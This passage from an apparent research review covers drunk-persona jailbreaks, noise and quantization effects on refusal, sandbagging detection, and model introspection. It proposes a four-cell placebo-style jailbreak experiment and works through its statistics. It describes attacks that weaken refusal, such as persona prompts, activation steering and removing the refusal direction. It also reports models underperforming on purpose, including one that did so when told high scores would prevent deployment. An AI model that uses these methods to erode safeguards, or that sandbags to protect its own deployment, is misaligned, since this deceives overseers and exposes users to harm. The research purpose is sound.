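Deleting whole layers does much broader harm. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models kept at most 7% of their original score in mathematics and at most 5% in calling software tools. They kept more of their safety score, which rewards refusing unsafe requests and answering harmless ones. After correction for what a model would score by chance, 29% to 64% of it remained.

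When researchers removed layers, mathematical ability failed before refusal did. Activation noise weakened refusal but left reasoning mostly intact. The side effects of damage therefore depend on the kind of damage. If a model playing a drunk still does arithmetic correctly, that rules out damage like the loss of a few layers, but not damage like activation noise.

### Training refusal to withstand noise

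If noise can wear refusal down, developers might train it to hold. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a short course of ordinary safety training, then added a step designed to resist disturbance. That step shifts the weights slightly in a random direction, measures how badly the model does on the safety data, measures again after an equal shift the opposite way, and moves the weights towards the better side. With θ for the weights, v for the random direction, β for the size of the shift and f for the model's error, the estimated slope is:

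[f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β

Repeating this favours weights that still produce refusals when they are changed slightly. The table gives attack success rates at the third level of activation noise, as scored by the HarmBench classifier.

| Stage | Undisturbed | Activation noise | Weights and activations at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| After ordinary safety training | 6.7% | 21.1% | 14.7% |
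| After the added step | 7.0% | 19.9% | 12.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary training. The added step contributed little, though it did beat an equal number of further ordinary training steps. The noise still added 12.9 points at the end, compared with 15.0 at the start, so the model was mainly safer before the noise was added. The model did become more resilient to 4-bit rounding, which added 5.3 points at the end, compared with 15.0 at the start.

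### Noise as a test of feigned incapacity

Adding noise to a model's weights normally lowers its scores, but it can raise them if the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below its ability. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) told models to answer questions wrongly and then added increasing amounts of noise. To answer wrongly on purpose, a model has to work out the right answer and then avoid it. Scores went up when the noise disrupted the second step before the first, which sometimes happened.

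They measured this with an improvement ratio, the best score at any noise level divided by the score with no noise. On one set of science questions, the ratio for Mistral-7B was 2.44 when it was underperforming and 1.07 when it was not. Phi-3-medium's ratio reached 10.3, partly because its score without noise was so low. No score can exceed 100%, so it must have started below 10%. Guessing on four-option questions gives about 25%, so noise that only made the model guess would have more than doubled its score.

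Results on mathematics problems are better evidence, because lucky guesses are unlikely. The ratio was 1.86 for Mistral-7B and 5.0 for a model trained to hide its mathematical ability unless the prompt contained a password. In the most interesting case, Mistral Large was not instructed to underperform, but its score on a mathematics test dropped when it was given a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. Noise then raised the score by a factor of 1.5.

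The noise test gave less encouraging results in a later study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train models to underperform secretly and another team try to catch them. When the researchers tried the noise test afterwards, the average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.04 on tasks where they were not. Scores often rose even when the researchers had supplied the password and the model was no longer holding back. The ratio was about 2 in models that had been prompted to underperform. The test therefore seems to work best on a model that is following an instruction, as a model playing a role is.

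The pattern of wrong answers can also help distinguish lost ability from deliberate failure. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, asked Claude Opus 5 to perform at 20% of its ability on four-option questions, and it got 1.2% right. A model that had lost its knowledge would have scored about 25% by guessing. They also trained a small model to reach chosen lower scores, and at the lowest ones, up to 97% of its new errors fell on a single answer letter. No naturally weak model in their comparison chose any one letter even 30% of the time. These signs are not foolproof, because someone who knows about the letter bias can correct for it. When the drunk persona in Doudkin's science test gave a letter, it scored at about chance, so there is no sign that the model was avoiding right answers.

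The noise test would be harder to apply to refusal. Mild noise might bring refusals back if the persona works as an act that noise can disrupt, whereas more noise should only reduce refusals further if the persona has damaged refusal. But noise can also weaken refusal itself, so refusals would also fall if the act withstood noise better than refusal did. Only a rise in refusals would therefore be informative, and only if the model still answered harmless requests.

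### Which marks identify real damage

One might expect real damage to grow with the dose, to occur regardless of what a role means, to harm other abilities and to produce degenerate output. Growth with dose has the best support, from both the activation noise and the scaled rounding errors, but there are exceptions. Gan and colleagues found that weight noise barely affected accuracy on reasoning questions until the model suddenly collapsed. A model following a script could also show a dose-response, since it may write a very drunk character as more reckless than a tipsy one. The useful test is whether compliance varies with the size of a disturbance when the story stays the same.

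None of these experiments gave the damaged model a role, so they can't show that the effects of damage are independent of a role's meaning. They do show that the effects depend on the pattern of the damage, since disturbances of equal size pushed the same model towards either compliance or refusal. This counts against the simplest degradation account. It also confirms that finding no effect from a random control doesn't rule out damage from a persona.

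Side effects and degenerate output can indicate real damage, but their absence is only weak evidence against it. Broad damage to a network ruins its mathematics and strong noise ruins its prose, yet Kaya's half-strength error changed refusal while leaving text prediction almost untouched. A model playing a drunk persona can also show both signs without any damage.

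## Can a model be misled about its own state?

In a balanced placebo experiment on language models, researchers would falsely tell some models that they are impaired and would impair others without telling them. This works only if the models in the first group treat the claim as true of themselves and those in the second don't notice the impairment. Here, a model notices an impairment if its answers about its own state change when the impairment is present, in a way that the text in its context can't explain.

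### Performance, assertion and permission

A prompt about drunkenness can tell the model to act drunk, make a claim about its state (for example, that noise is disturbing its activations), or say that errors will be excused. Only the claim resembles a psychologist telling a subject that a drink contains alcohol, because acting drunk or being excused for errors doesn't require a belief that one is impaired.

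The published drunk prompts elicit a performance. Shetty and colleagues wanted their persona to produce text like that of a model "impersonating a drunk human", and Doudkin's alcohol sentence encouraged a loose, conversational manner. Playing a drunk also tends to imply permission to misbehave, because human writing has many drunks who get away with things. These prompts can therefore show what happens when a model plays a drunk, but not what would happen if it believed it was impaired.

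To isolate performance, an experimenter could ask for a drunk writer's style while telling the model that it is running normally and that its usual rules apply. To isolate assertion, the experimenter would tell the model that noise is affecting its activations and ask it to answer as it normally would, without mentioning a character, alcohol or any allowance for mistakes. To isolate permission, the experimenter would tell the model that mistakes carry no penalty, without mentioning a role or a disturbance. The assertion test also needs a control prompt that makes the same statement about a different model, so that it still mentions noise but makes no claim about the model that is answering.

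Even careful wording can't completely separate framing effects from genuine mechanism. A model told that it is impaired may infer that people will forgive its mistakes. The statement may also cue it to act impaired, just as naming a psychology experiment led one model to reproduce the expected result.

An assertion can at least change what models report about themselves. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models had a tool whose description promised relief, for example by clearing "internal buffers", although the tool did nothing for their task. Their reports of their own state shifted, and in Gemini and Grok the shift persisted even when the prompt told them to ignore such language and report only on the task. The reports alone don't show whether the words changed the models' processing, as a placebo can affect a patient, or whether the models just wrote what someone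 who felt relieved would write.

### Concept injection

Researchers test whether a model can notice a real disturbance to its internal state by creating one and asking the model about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) introduced the usual method, concept injection. The experimenter asks the model to talk about a concept, such as bread, records its activations, and subtracts the average activations for other words to get a direction for bread. The experimenter then tells the model that a researcher may have injected a "thought" and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. While the model reads this prompt and answers, the experimenter steers its activations along the bread direction at one layer.

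At the best layer and strength, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, they never claimed to detect one. They reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so they could not have inferred it from their own text. Lindsey had to make random directions much larger to get any response, and even then the model detected only 9 out of 100.

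The wording of the question strongly affected the answers. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. Only two of the 50 replies in the injection trials suggested that the model had recognised what was happening.

Lindsey also misled models about their own intentions. He forced a model's reply to be an unrelated word, then asked whether it had meant to say that word. Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident. When he added the word's direction to the activations before the forced reply, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Adding the direction during the question instead did not have this effect. Editing activations can therefore make a model report its past state falsely, even when the prompt contains no false statement.

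### Noticing that something is wrong, but not what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of trials at its best layer, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 405B were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, although the researchers ran only 30 and 50 such trials.

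The wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models detect an anomaly without reliable access to its content, then fill in a likely word.

At least one model seems to do better. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested six models that accept images. Gemma-3-27B detected and named injected concepts in 35% of trials, with false alarms in 0.3%. When the researchers made the same injection but asked only for the first word that came to mind, the model named the concept in about 3%. The injection therefore did more than make the model more likely to say the word. None of the other five models showed a comparable advantage.

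Even vague detection could be a problem for a placebo experiment. If a drinker in the anti-placebo cell feels strange without knowing why, the experiment is no longer a good test of what alcohol does to someone who feels sober. The same would apply to a model that detects an anomaly but can't identify it.

### A general drift towards "yes"

An injection can also make a model say yes to everything. Researchers check for this by asking questions whose correct answer is no, then subtracting any shift on those questions:

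net signal = (shift towards "yes" about the injection) − (shift towards "yes" on control questions)

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B, using control questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The net signal, measured in the model's raw scores for each word, was −0.006 with an uncertainty of 0.033, so all of the apparent detection was a drift towards "yes".

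Lindsey found no such drift in Claude on unrelated questions, but obvious factual questions can be too easy a control. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, then stopped the injection before asking about them. When the prompt included a document explaining how such introspection might work, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one. On questions whose answer was obviously no, it shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points.

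That comparison is weaker than it looks. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is a shift of 4.4 in log-odds. If a control question started with a 0.001% chance of "yes", the same shift would raise it only to about 0.08%, which would look like no effect. Questions without a clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better control because they start near 50%. A shift of 4.4 would push them to almost 99%, but they moved by at most 8 points, which rules out a uniform drift of that size.

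Some doubt remains, because the model's answers to questions it often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, also shifted by up to 25.8 points. With some prompts, they shifted more than its answer to the question about injection did. The disturbance may partly make the model less certain about any question it often gets wrong, including questions about itself.

Lederman and Mahowald gave Qwen control questions that closely resembled the real one, which asked whether it had received an injection. When they asked whether another model had received one, at many layers Qwen said yes as often as when asked about itself. Even at a layer where it mainly reported its own injections, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It still said yes more often about its own injection than to any of these control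 questions, which is some evidence of detection at that layer.

Asking a model to compare sentences avoids the drift, because a tendency to say yes doesn't help it answer. Hahami and colleagues injected a direction into one of five sentences and asked the model which one they had changed. The 8-billion-parameter Llama could locate the change under the right conditions, even though its yes-or-no answers were worthless. At the best layer and strength, it chose correctly about 88% of the time, against 20% by chance. Its accuracy depended heavily on the settings. With ten sentences, its average over all layers and strengths was only 16.8%, against 10% by chance.

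### Can a model tell an injection from a prompt?

A model that reports a disturbance in its activations may only be detecting that the situation is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding a condition in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. A model that can monitor its own activations should be able to distinguish this prompt from a real injection of the concept into its activations.

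When the only choices were an injection or nothing, Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 48.5% of trials with the obsessive prompt, but in only 10.9% of trials with a real injection. It never reported one in trials with neither the prompt nor an injection. This test was slightly unfair because the choices did not include the prompt as the cause, so Singh and colleagues added that option. The table gives Llama-3.1-70B's answers with one of the two wordings they tried.

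| What the researchers did | Model said "nothing" | Model said "injection" | Model said "prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Used the obsessive prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After a real injection, Llama named the prompt as the cause almost as often as the injection. With the other wording, it performed near chance and tended to answer "injection" regardless of what had happened, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered "nothing". Singh and colleagues concluded that the models may be sensitive to irregularity in general, and that detecting injections is not enough to show that they monitor their own activations.

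However, Llama's answers in the table don't look like pure guesses, because the answer was "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after an obsessive prompt, although the results varied widely between concepts. Llama also failed to report the obsessive prompt in more than half of the trials, even though the evidence was written just above the question, so some of its errors may reflect difficulty with the task.

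*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also gives evidence that odd text isn't enough to explain every success. Three models had to say which of ten positions contained an injected concept, and all of them did better than chance. When the researchers wrote the concept's name there instead of injecting it, accuracy stayed low.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues told Qwen that someone had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept, when they had actually changed its activations. Qwen detected the injection about as well as it did when the description was true. This makes it more plausible that a model could notice a disturbance and accept a false cover story for it, much as the anti-placebo subjects believed that a second, fake drug was causing their symptoms.

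### Is an anti-placebo cell possible?

Models can easily detect some disturbances to their activations, so an experimenter can't assume that meaningless noise will go unnoticed. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, disturbed the activations on one sentence by adding random noise or by setting random entries to zero (dropout). All eight models they tested could pick out the disturbed sentence from two with at least 80% accuracy, and most reached 100%. When shown only one sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed, the models said yes to an undisturbed one at most 12.6% of the time. At the strongest noise that left them able to answer simple questions, most said yes to a disturbed one at least 95.9% of the time.

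Models do not report some other disturbances. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, asked compressed models whether they had an anomaly and how many bits their weights used. The models' answers were unreliable, even after they saw samples of their own writing. Yet a simple classifier could distinguish the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions from their activations with nearly 100% accuracy after the first compressed layer. Kaya found that 4-bit compression can also change how often a model complies with harmful requests. A compressed model might therefore be impaired without reporting it, as the anti-placebo cell requires, though the two studies used different models.

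A disturbance can strongly affect behaviour without the model reporting it. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, steered models along a direction associated with pain and offered them a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% when steered towards sadness. In a separate set of 2,880 steered trials, it never reported pain. A classifier distinguished pain from sadness in the activations with 98% to 100% accuracy. After extra training, four of the five model versions reported the state correctly on new tasks, so the information was available to them.

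To control for clues in the text, Ferrara showed the model the same altered answer in a second run without the steering, so that anything it reported had to come from the words. Ferrara also tested random directions, scaled to disrupt the output as much as the pain direction did. The result also held when the steering stayed on while the model answered the question. At about the strength used in earlier work on the pain direction, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of these reports. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found a similar failure in eight open models, none of which did better than chance at saying whether someone had altered their computation.

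The kind of disturbance may explain some of the disagreement. Fornasiere and colleagues changed one sentence and left the rest of the prompt clean, which gave the model something to compare it with. Compression affects every token, so the model has no clean text for comparison. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ferrara's main test also left the question and the answer undisturbed. Asking a model to choose between two labelled answers may reveal more than asking it to describe its state.

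A model may also detect an injection without reporting it. In the Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied, the middle layers signalled an injection, but the last few weakened the signal. Without the explanatory document, an injection raised the chance of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced a similar effect in Gemma-3-27B to features that promote "no" as a default answer. Removing the refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

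That result complicates a study of jailbreaks, because a disturbance that weakens refusal might also weaken the tendency to deny an unusual internal state. The anti-placebo cell would then fail most often in the models whose refusals the disturbance had weakened most.

### What a manipulation check should measure

Researchers can check a model's "beliefs" in a way that is impossible with people. They can copy the conversation just before the harmful request, ask the model about its state in one copy, and send the request in the other. The question then can't alter the behaviour under study or give away the deception.

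The check should include undisturbed runs, control questions and several wordings. The control questions should resemble the real one and be about as likely to get a "yes" before any disturbance. Asking which of two passages someone disturbed would remove the drift towards "yes". Ferrara's control would show how much the model could have worked out from its own text. The wording should vary because the answers can change with it. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that, with one paraphrase of the instructions, Gemma reported an injected thought on 93% of pictures of objects, although they had injected nothing.

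The experimenter should also ask the model about its state without assigning it a persona. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, turning the conversation into a story or a dialogue between named characters led Gemma to claim falsely that it had detected a disturbance. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that suppressing features related to deception and role-play made Llama 3.3 70B claim subjective experience almost every time, while strengthening them made it deny having any. A drunk persona might likewise change the model's self-reports without affecting whether it has registered a disturbance.

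Even under good conditions, a model's "yes" is weak evidence that it has accepted a false statement about itself. It may be repeating the prompt, agreeing with the user, or playing the role that the statement suggests. Training a classifier to identify the condition from the model's activations isn't enough to show acceptance either, since compression is clearly detectable in the activations of compressed models that can't report it.

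How the model uses the information would be better evidence. Singh and colleagues suggest looking for effects on hedging or calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose an experimenter tells the model in the prompt that a disturbance has made its arithmetic unreliable. If the model treats this as true, it should become less confident in its own sums and more willing to pass them to a calculator, but its confidence in another model's sums should stay the same. A model acting impaired might hedge too, so the experimenter should compare these results with the model's behavior when it is asked only to pretend that its arithmetic is unreliable.

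The main analysis should keep every trial, whatever the check shows. Dropping trials in which a secretly disturbed model answered "yes" could bias the result in the same way as excluding participants who became suspicious about their drinks from an alcohol study.

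## How would a jailbreak test cross what a model is told with what is done to it?

No published experiment appears to test a language model in all four cells of the balanced placebo design. Shetty et al. and Doudkin used prompts that cast models as drunk or drugged without impairing them, while the studies of noise and compression impaired models without giving them a role. A jailbreak test that crosses role with impairment is therefore still a proposal, although researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

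Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, came closest. They found a direction in Gemma-3-27B's activations that tracks which of two tasks the model will choose, and they steered along it with and without a persona. Under an evil persona, the unsteered model complied with none of the harmful requests, apparently because it refused to play the part. Steering raised its compliance to 95%. With the same steering and no persona, compliance was 45%. If x is the rate with neither persona nor steering, the interaction in percentage points is:

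(95 − 0) − (45 − x) = 50 + x

Steering therefore added at least 50 points more under the evil persona, whatever x is. But the direction has a meaning, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a story from the effect of damage. Steering made the evil persona's replies more evil but not the default assistant's, which suggests that it strengthens whatever character is active. A random direction of the same size had no effect on the model's choices between tasks.

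*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) combined several persona instructions with removal of the refusal direction. On borderline requests, removal raised compliance from 75% to 100% in an OLMo model and from 70% to 95% in a Llama model. In OLMo, the differences between personas almost disappeared. No persona can raise a rate of 100%, so this result doesn't show that the personas had stopped mattering. A four-cell test needs a perturbation and a role that each weaken refusal only partly.

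### The four cells

The test crosses what the prompt says about the model's state with whether the experimenter perturbs the model, which means changing its activations or weights without changing the prompt.

| | Unperturbed | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| **Told it is running normally** | Neither | Perturbed only |
| **Told it is drunk** | Told only | Both |

The model gets the same harmful requests in every cell, with the same system message, length limit and sampling settings. The perturbed-only cell corresponds to the anti-placebo drinkers, who drank alcohol but thought it was tonic.

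Those drinkers heard a false statement about their glass, so the cells in the top row need a statement too, and its wording matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) measured how often a model produced a marker that depended on whether it seemed to be under evaluation. Adding a sentence that denied the scenario was an evaluation cut the marker's rate almost to zero. A sentence saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. The top row should therefore explicitly deny any impairment, since describing an ordinary setting would leave the possibility open. A few extra runs with no statement would show whether the denial itself affects refusal.

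Experimenters should run the four cells in two versions, because giving a model a drunk persona is a request to perform, not a real claim about its state. The persona version addresses the practical question of why this kind of jailbreak works. The other version uses a prompt stating that noise is disturbing the model, which is true in one column and false in the other. This second version is the proper balanced placebo experiment, and it needs the checks on what the model accepts about its own state.

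### Control roles

A drunk persona changes the model's supposed state, but it also brings in a writing style, a social setting and a set of excuses. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) describes this problem in simulated experiments, where changing one detail of an ambiguous prompt can also change what a model assumes about things the prompt leaves out. It proposes revealing the experimental design to the model, but that would defeat the purpose here because the model would learn that the statement about its state might be false. Control roles are a better solution because each one keeps some features of the drunk persona and drops others.

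| Role | Impaired | Permitted to misbehave | Familiar from human writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drunk | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Sober rule-breaker | No | Implied | Yes |
| Careful drunk | Yes | Explicitly not | Somewhat |
| Taker of an invented drug | Yes | Not mentioned | No |

If the sober rule-breaker persona complies with harmful requests as often as the drunk persona, intoxication adds nothing beyond a general disregard for rules. The careful drunk persona slurs and loses track of things but still refuses harmful requests, so it tests the effect of permission. The invented drug is described as having the same effects as alcohol, so it tests whether the stories people tell about drink matter.

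The roles should not describe the behaviour that the test scores. Bose points out that his agreeable persona valued "group harmony", which in an experiment on conformity is close to an instruction to conform. The role of a sober rule-breaker could describe someone who ignores dress codes and parking restrictions, without mentioning answering dangerous questions.

Each role also needs several wordings. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) studied surveys in which language models play the respondents, and warn that a conclusion can depend on an arbitrary choice of phrase. They also show that two standard tests for paired data, the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, are invalid under a realistic model of the data that includes this variation. With a thousand replies to one description of a drunk, we can estimate the effect of that description well,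 but the effect of the role in general much less well. The analysis should treat the wordings, like the requests, as a sample from many possible ones.

### Harmless twins and separate scores

The test needs to pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, to distinguish a general loss of caution from a change in how the model treats harm.

Good twins are hard to write. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote theirs by hand and later found two faulty ones, including a "harmless" request that was still harmful. Removing both pairs changed each estimated effect on their final test requests by at most 0.81 points, but such errors would matter more in a smaller test. People who don't know the purpose of the experiment should check the twins before they are given to any model.

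Every reply to a harmful request then gets one of four labels: refusal, compliance, degenerate output, or something else, such as a safe alternative. The compliance rate should be a share of all requests. Counting only coherent replies would repeat the mistake of dropping suspicious drinkers, because the remaining replies might come from easier requests.

The test needs to score general ability separately in every cell, using harmless tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, without deducting marks for untidy formatting.

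### Setting the strength of the perturbation

The experimenter should choose the perturbation's strength on harmless tasks and fix it before sending any harmful requests. Otherwise they would be tempted to keep adjusting it until compliance rose, which would bias the result and amount to searching for an attack.

Fornasiere and colleagues offer a usable procedure for choosing the noise strength. They added noise to the activations on one sentence and asked an easy comprehension question, such as which of two sentences was about animals. Their upper limit was the last strength they tried before accuracy fell below 95%. They also set a lower limit, below which a model could only guess which sentence they had perturbed. The upper limit for one model was more than 60 times that for another, so a strength copied from a different study could have almost no effect or leave the model unable to understand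 the text. These limits apply to noise on a single sentence. Noise throughout the prompt and reply would do more damage and needs its own calibration.

The lower limit matters for the perturbed-only cell because a perturbation too weak for the model to detect gives it no evidence against the statement that it is running normally. Nobody has shown that noise this weak can affect refusal. If it can't, the test will have the same problem as alcohol experiments at higher doses, where participants can feel any dose large enough to study.

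Testing several strengths below the upper limit would show how compliance changes with dose. To test the simplest degradation account, one strength should move the activations on harmless requests as far as the drunk persona does. Each strength also needs many versions with different random patterns. If their effects vary as much as those of Kaya's random versions of Llama, variation between versions alone gives a standard error of 2 points for an average over six versions and about 1.1 points for an average over 20.

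Perturbations can be matched by size or by how much they disrupt the model, and two vectors of the same size can affect a model very differently. Ferrara matched on disruption, rescaling three random directions until they changed the model's next-word probabilities on 16 neutral tasks as much as the pain direction did, to within 3%. Matching on disruption controls better for general damage, while matching on size tests the claim that distance alone weakens refusal.

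Even a well-calibrated perturbation will have different side effects from a prompt. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting for 50 personas, traits and writing styles. A judge model gave steered replies 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted ones. Steered replies scored 44.0 for relevance to the question, and prompted ones scored 78.6 or 82.4, depending on the model. Some of that gap may come from steering too strongly, since Bas and Novak tried a wide range of strengths.

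Steering did slightly better than prompting at producing personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 with the same model) but much worse at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1). A prompt that names Marie Curie lets the model use what it learned about her in training wherever that is relevant. Steering adds the same vector at every word, whether or not it suits the sentence, which probably explains why steered replies go off topic.

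As Bas and Novak increased the strength, expression of the trait generally rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance kept falling. Compliance in a jailbreak test could follow the same curve, in which case a drop at high strength would mean that the model could no longer write a useful answer. The separate score for degenerate output guards against mistaking that drop for a recovery of refusal.

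### A worked example

Suppose a test uses 200 harmful requests in each cell. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Cell | Refused | Complied | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Told only | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| Perturbed only | 78% | 10% | 12% |
| Both | 38% | 44% | 18% |

The perturbation alone raises compliance by 6 points. A program that counted every reply without a refusal as a success would measure an 18-point rise.

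The role adds 20 points to compliance in the unperturbed model and 34 in the perturbed one:

interaction = (44 − 10) − (24 − 4) = 14 points

If the four cells are independent, the standard error is:

√{[(0.04 × 0.96) + (0.24 × 0.76) + (0.10 × 0.90) + (0.44 × 0.56)] / 200} = 0.053, or 5.3 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 24 points. A researcher could reasonably report that the role and the perturbation amplify each other.

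The same data look different in log-odds. The odds of compliance are the share of requests the model answers divided by the share it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

interaction = [log(0.44/0.56) − log(0.10/0.90)] − [log(0.24/0.76) − log(0.04/0.96)] = 1.96 − 2.03 = −0.07

This is indistinguishable from zero, given its standard error of 0.48. The role multiplies the odds of compliance by 7.6 in the unperturbed model and by 7.1 in the perturbed one, so the amplification disappears on the odds scale. The role multiplies the compliance rate itself by 6 without the perturbation but only by 4.4 with it, so on that scale the two seem to weaken each other.

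All of these calculations are correct. Percentage points measure how many extra harmful answers people would receive, so they are the right scale for a developer deciding how dangerous a combination is. Log-odds are better suited to questions about mechanism if both factors add to a single underlying tendency to comply. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering and examples in the prompt combine in roughly this way. Under that assumption, an interaction of zero in log-odds would mean that the role and the perturbation push the model towards the same threshold without either changing how the other works.

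That reasoning has limits. The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted fails when steering is too strong, and they tested it only on concepts with two options, such as having a persona or not. They also steered in meaningful directions, so their theory gives no particular reason to expect the effects of random noise to add up in the same way. Because requests differ in how close they are to the threshold, pooling them can create a false interaction in log-odds or hide a real one. The analysis should therefore estimate a separate baseline for each request.

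Rates of exactly zero are also a problem because their log-odds are infinite. In the experiment by Gilg and colleagues, the unsteered evil persona had a rate of 0%, so the interaction is very large in percentage points but undefined in log-odds. A pilot study on separate requests could help the experimenter avoid requests that the model always refuses or always answers.

If the perturbation raises compliance under the ordinary drunk role but lowers it under the careful drunk role, the interaction doesn't depend on the scale, because no rescaling could make effects in opposite directions equal. Alcohol myopia is a reason to look for this pattern, since it holds that impaired people respond more strongly to whatever is most prominent, whether that is a provocation or a rule. The unperturbed model would need to comply sometimes under the careful drunk role, or the perturbation couldn't lower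 compliance.

### Pairing, blinding and pre-registration

Because every request appears in all four cells, the experimenter can calculate an interaction for each request and average them. With y as 1 for compliance and 0 for anything else:

d = y(both) − y(perturbed only) − y(told only) + y(neither)

Comparing conditions prompt by prompt removes much of the variation that comes from some requests being easier than others. When Kaya compressed Llama-3.2-3B, 54 of 400 jailbreak prompts stopped working and 13 started to, so the success rate fell by 10.3 points. The standard error of that drop is 2.0 points with paired prompts, and would be 3.4 if the two versions had received different prompts. Matching the paired precision without pairing would take about three times as many prompts. Pairing may help less with an interaction, which depends on four replies that could each change for trivial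 reasons. Another run using a model altered in a way that should not matter, such as Kaya's 8-bit copies, would show how large an interaction can arise by accident.

Whoever labels the replies should not know which cell they came from. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand in random order, with no indication of which version of the model wrote them. Based on these labels, 38.3% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies were harmful, but the judge model found only 21.1%. If a judge misses half of the harmful replies in every cell, the hypothetical 14-point interaction shrinks to 7 points. If it misses more of them in the perturbed cells, where replies ramble, it can hide an interaction or reverse its sign.

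It is hard to hide from the judge which cell a reply came from when the reply is full of slurred words. As a precaution, researchers can rewrite replies that people have already labelled in a drunken style, without changing their content, and check whether the judge's labels change. If they do, people should label the replies in the main experiment.

Pre-registration means writing down the analysis before collecting the data. For this test, the plan should name the main outcome, the scale for the interaction, the strengths of the perturbation, how to treat degenerate replies, and what happens if something goes wrong. Kaya had registered a minimum level of agreement between the judge and the human labels. Agreement fell below that level for two of the three models, so the human labels took priority in the main test. Gilg and colleagues extended their range of steering strengths after seeing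 some of the results, so they describe the range as exploratory. Chowdhury and colleagues used about a quarter of their requests to choose settings, another quarter to check them, and the remaining half for the final test.

The plan should also specify how small an interaction must be to count as absent. Kaya treated a change as negligible only if its 90% confidence interval lay entirely within 5 points of zero. In the invented example, the interval would extend almost 9 points on each side of the estimate, so 200 requests could never meet that standard. Meeting it would take about 600 independent requests per cell even if the estimate were exactly zero, though pairing should reduce that number.

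### What each pattern of results would mean

The table assumes that the perturbation stays below the limit set on harmless tasks.

| Result | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The drunk and the sober rule-breaker comply equally often, and the careful drunk rarely complies | The script account, with permission as the main ingredient | The careful drunk role may work as a plain safety reminder |
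| The invented drug works as well as alcohol | The described effects matter more than stories about drink | The model may treat any drug as alcohol |
| The careful drunk complies almost as often as the ordinary drunk | The degradation account | The model may ignore the instruction to refuse |
| Perturbation alone raises compliance, on average over many random versions | Refusal is vulnerable to general damage | The role may still work in some other way |
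| Perturbation alone has no effect | Evidence against the simplest degradation account | The role may do damage in one particular direction |
| The role and the perturbation interact in points but not in log-odds | Two separate pushes towards one threshold | The sample may be too small to detect an interaction in log-odds |
| Perturbation increases compliance for the ordinary drunk and reduces it for the careful one | Impairment makes the model depend more on prominent cues | Differences in wording between the two roles |
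| Refusals fall equally for harmful requests and their twins | A general loss of caution | Faulty twins |
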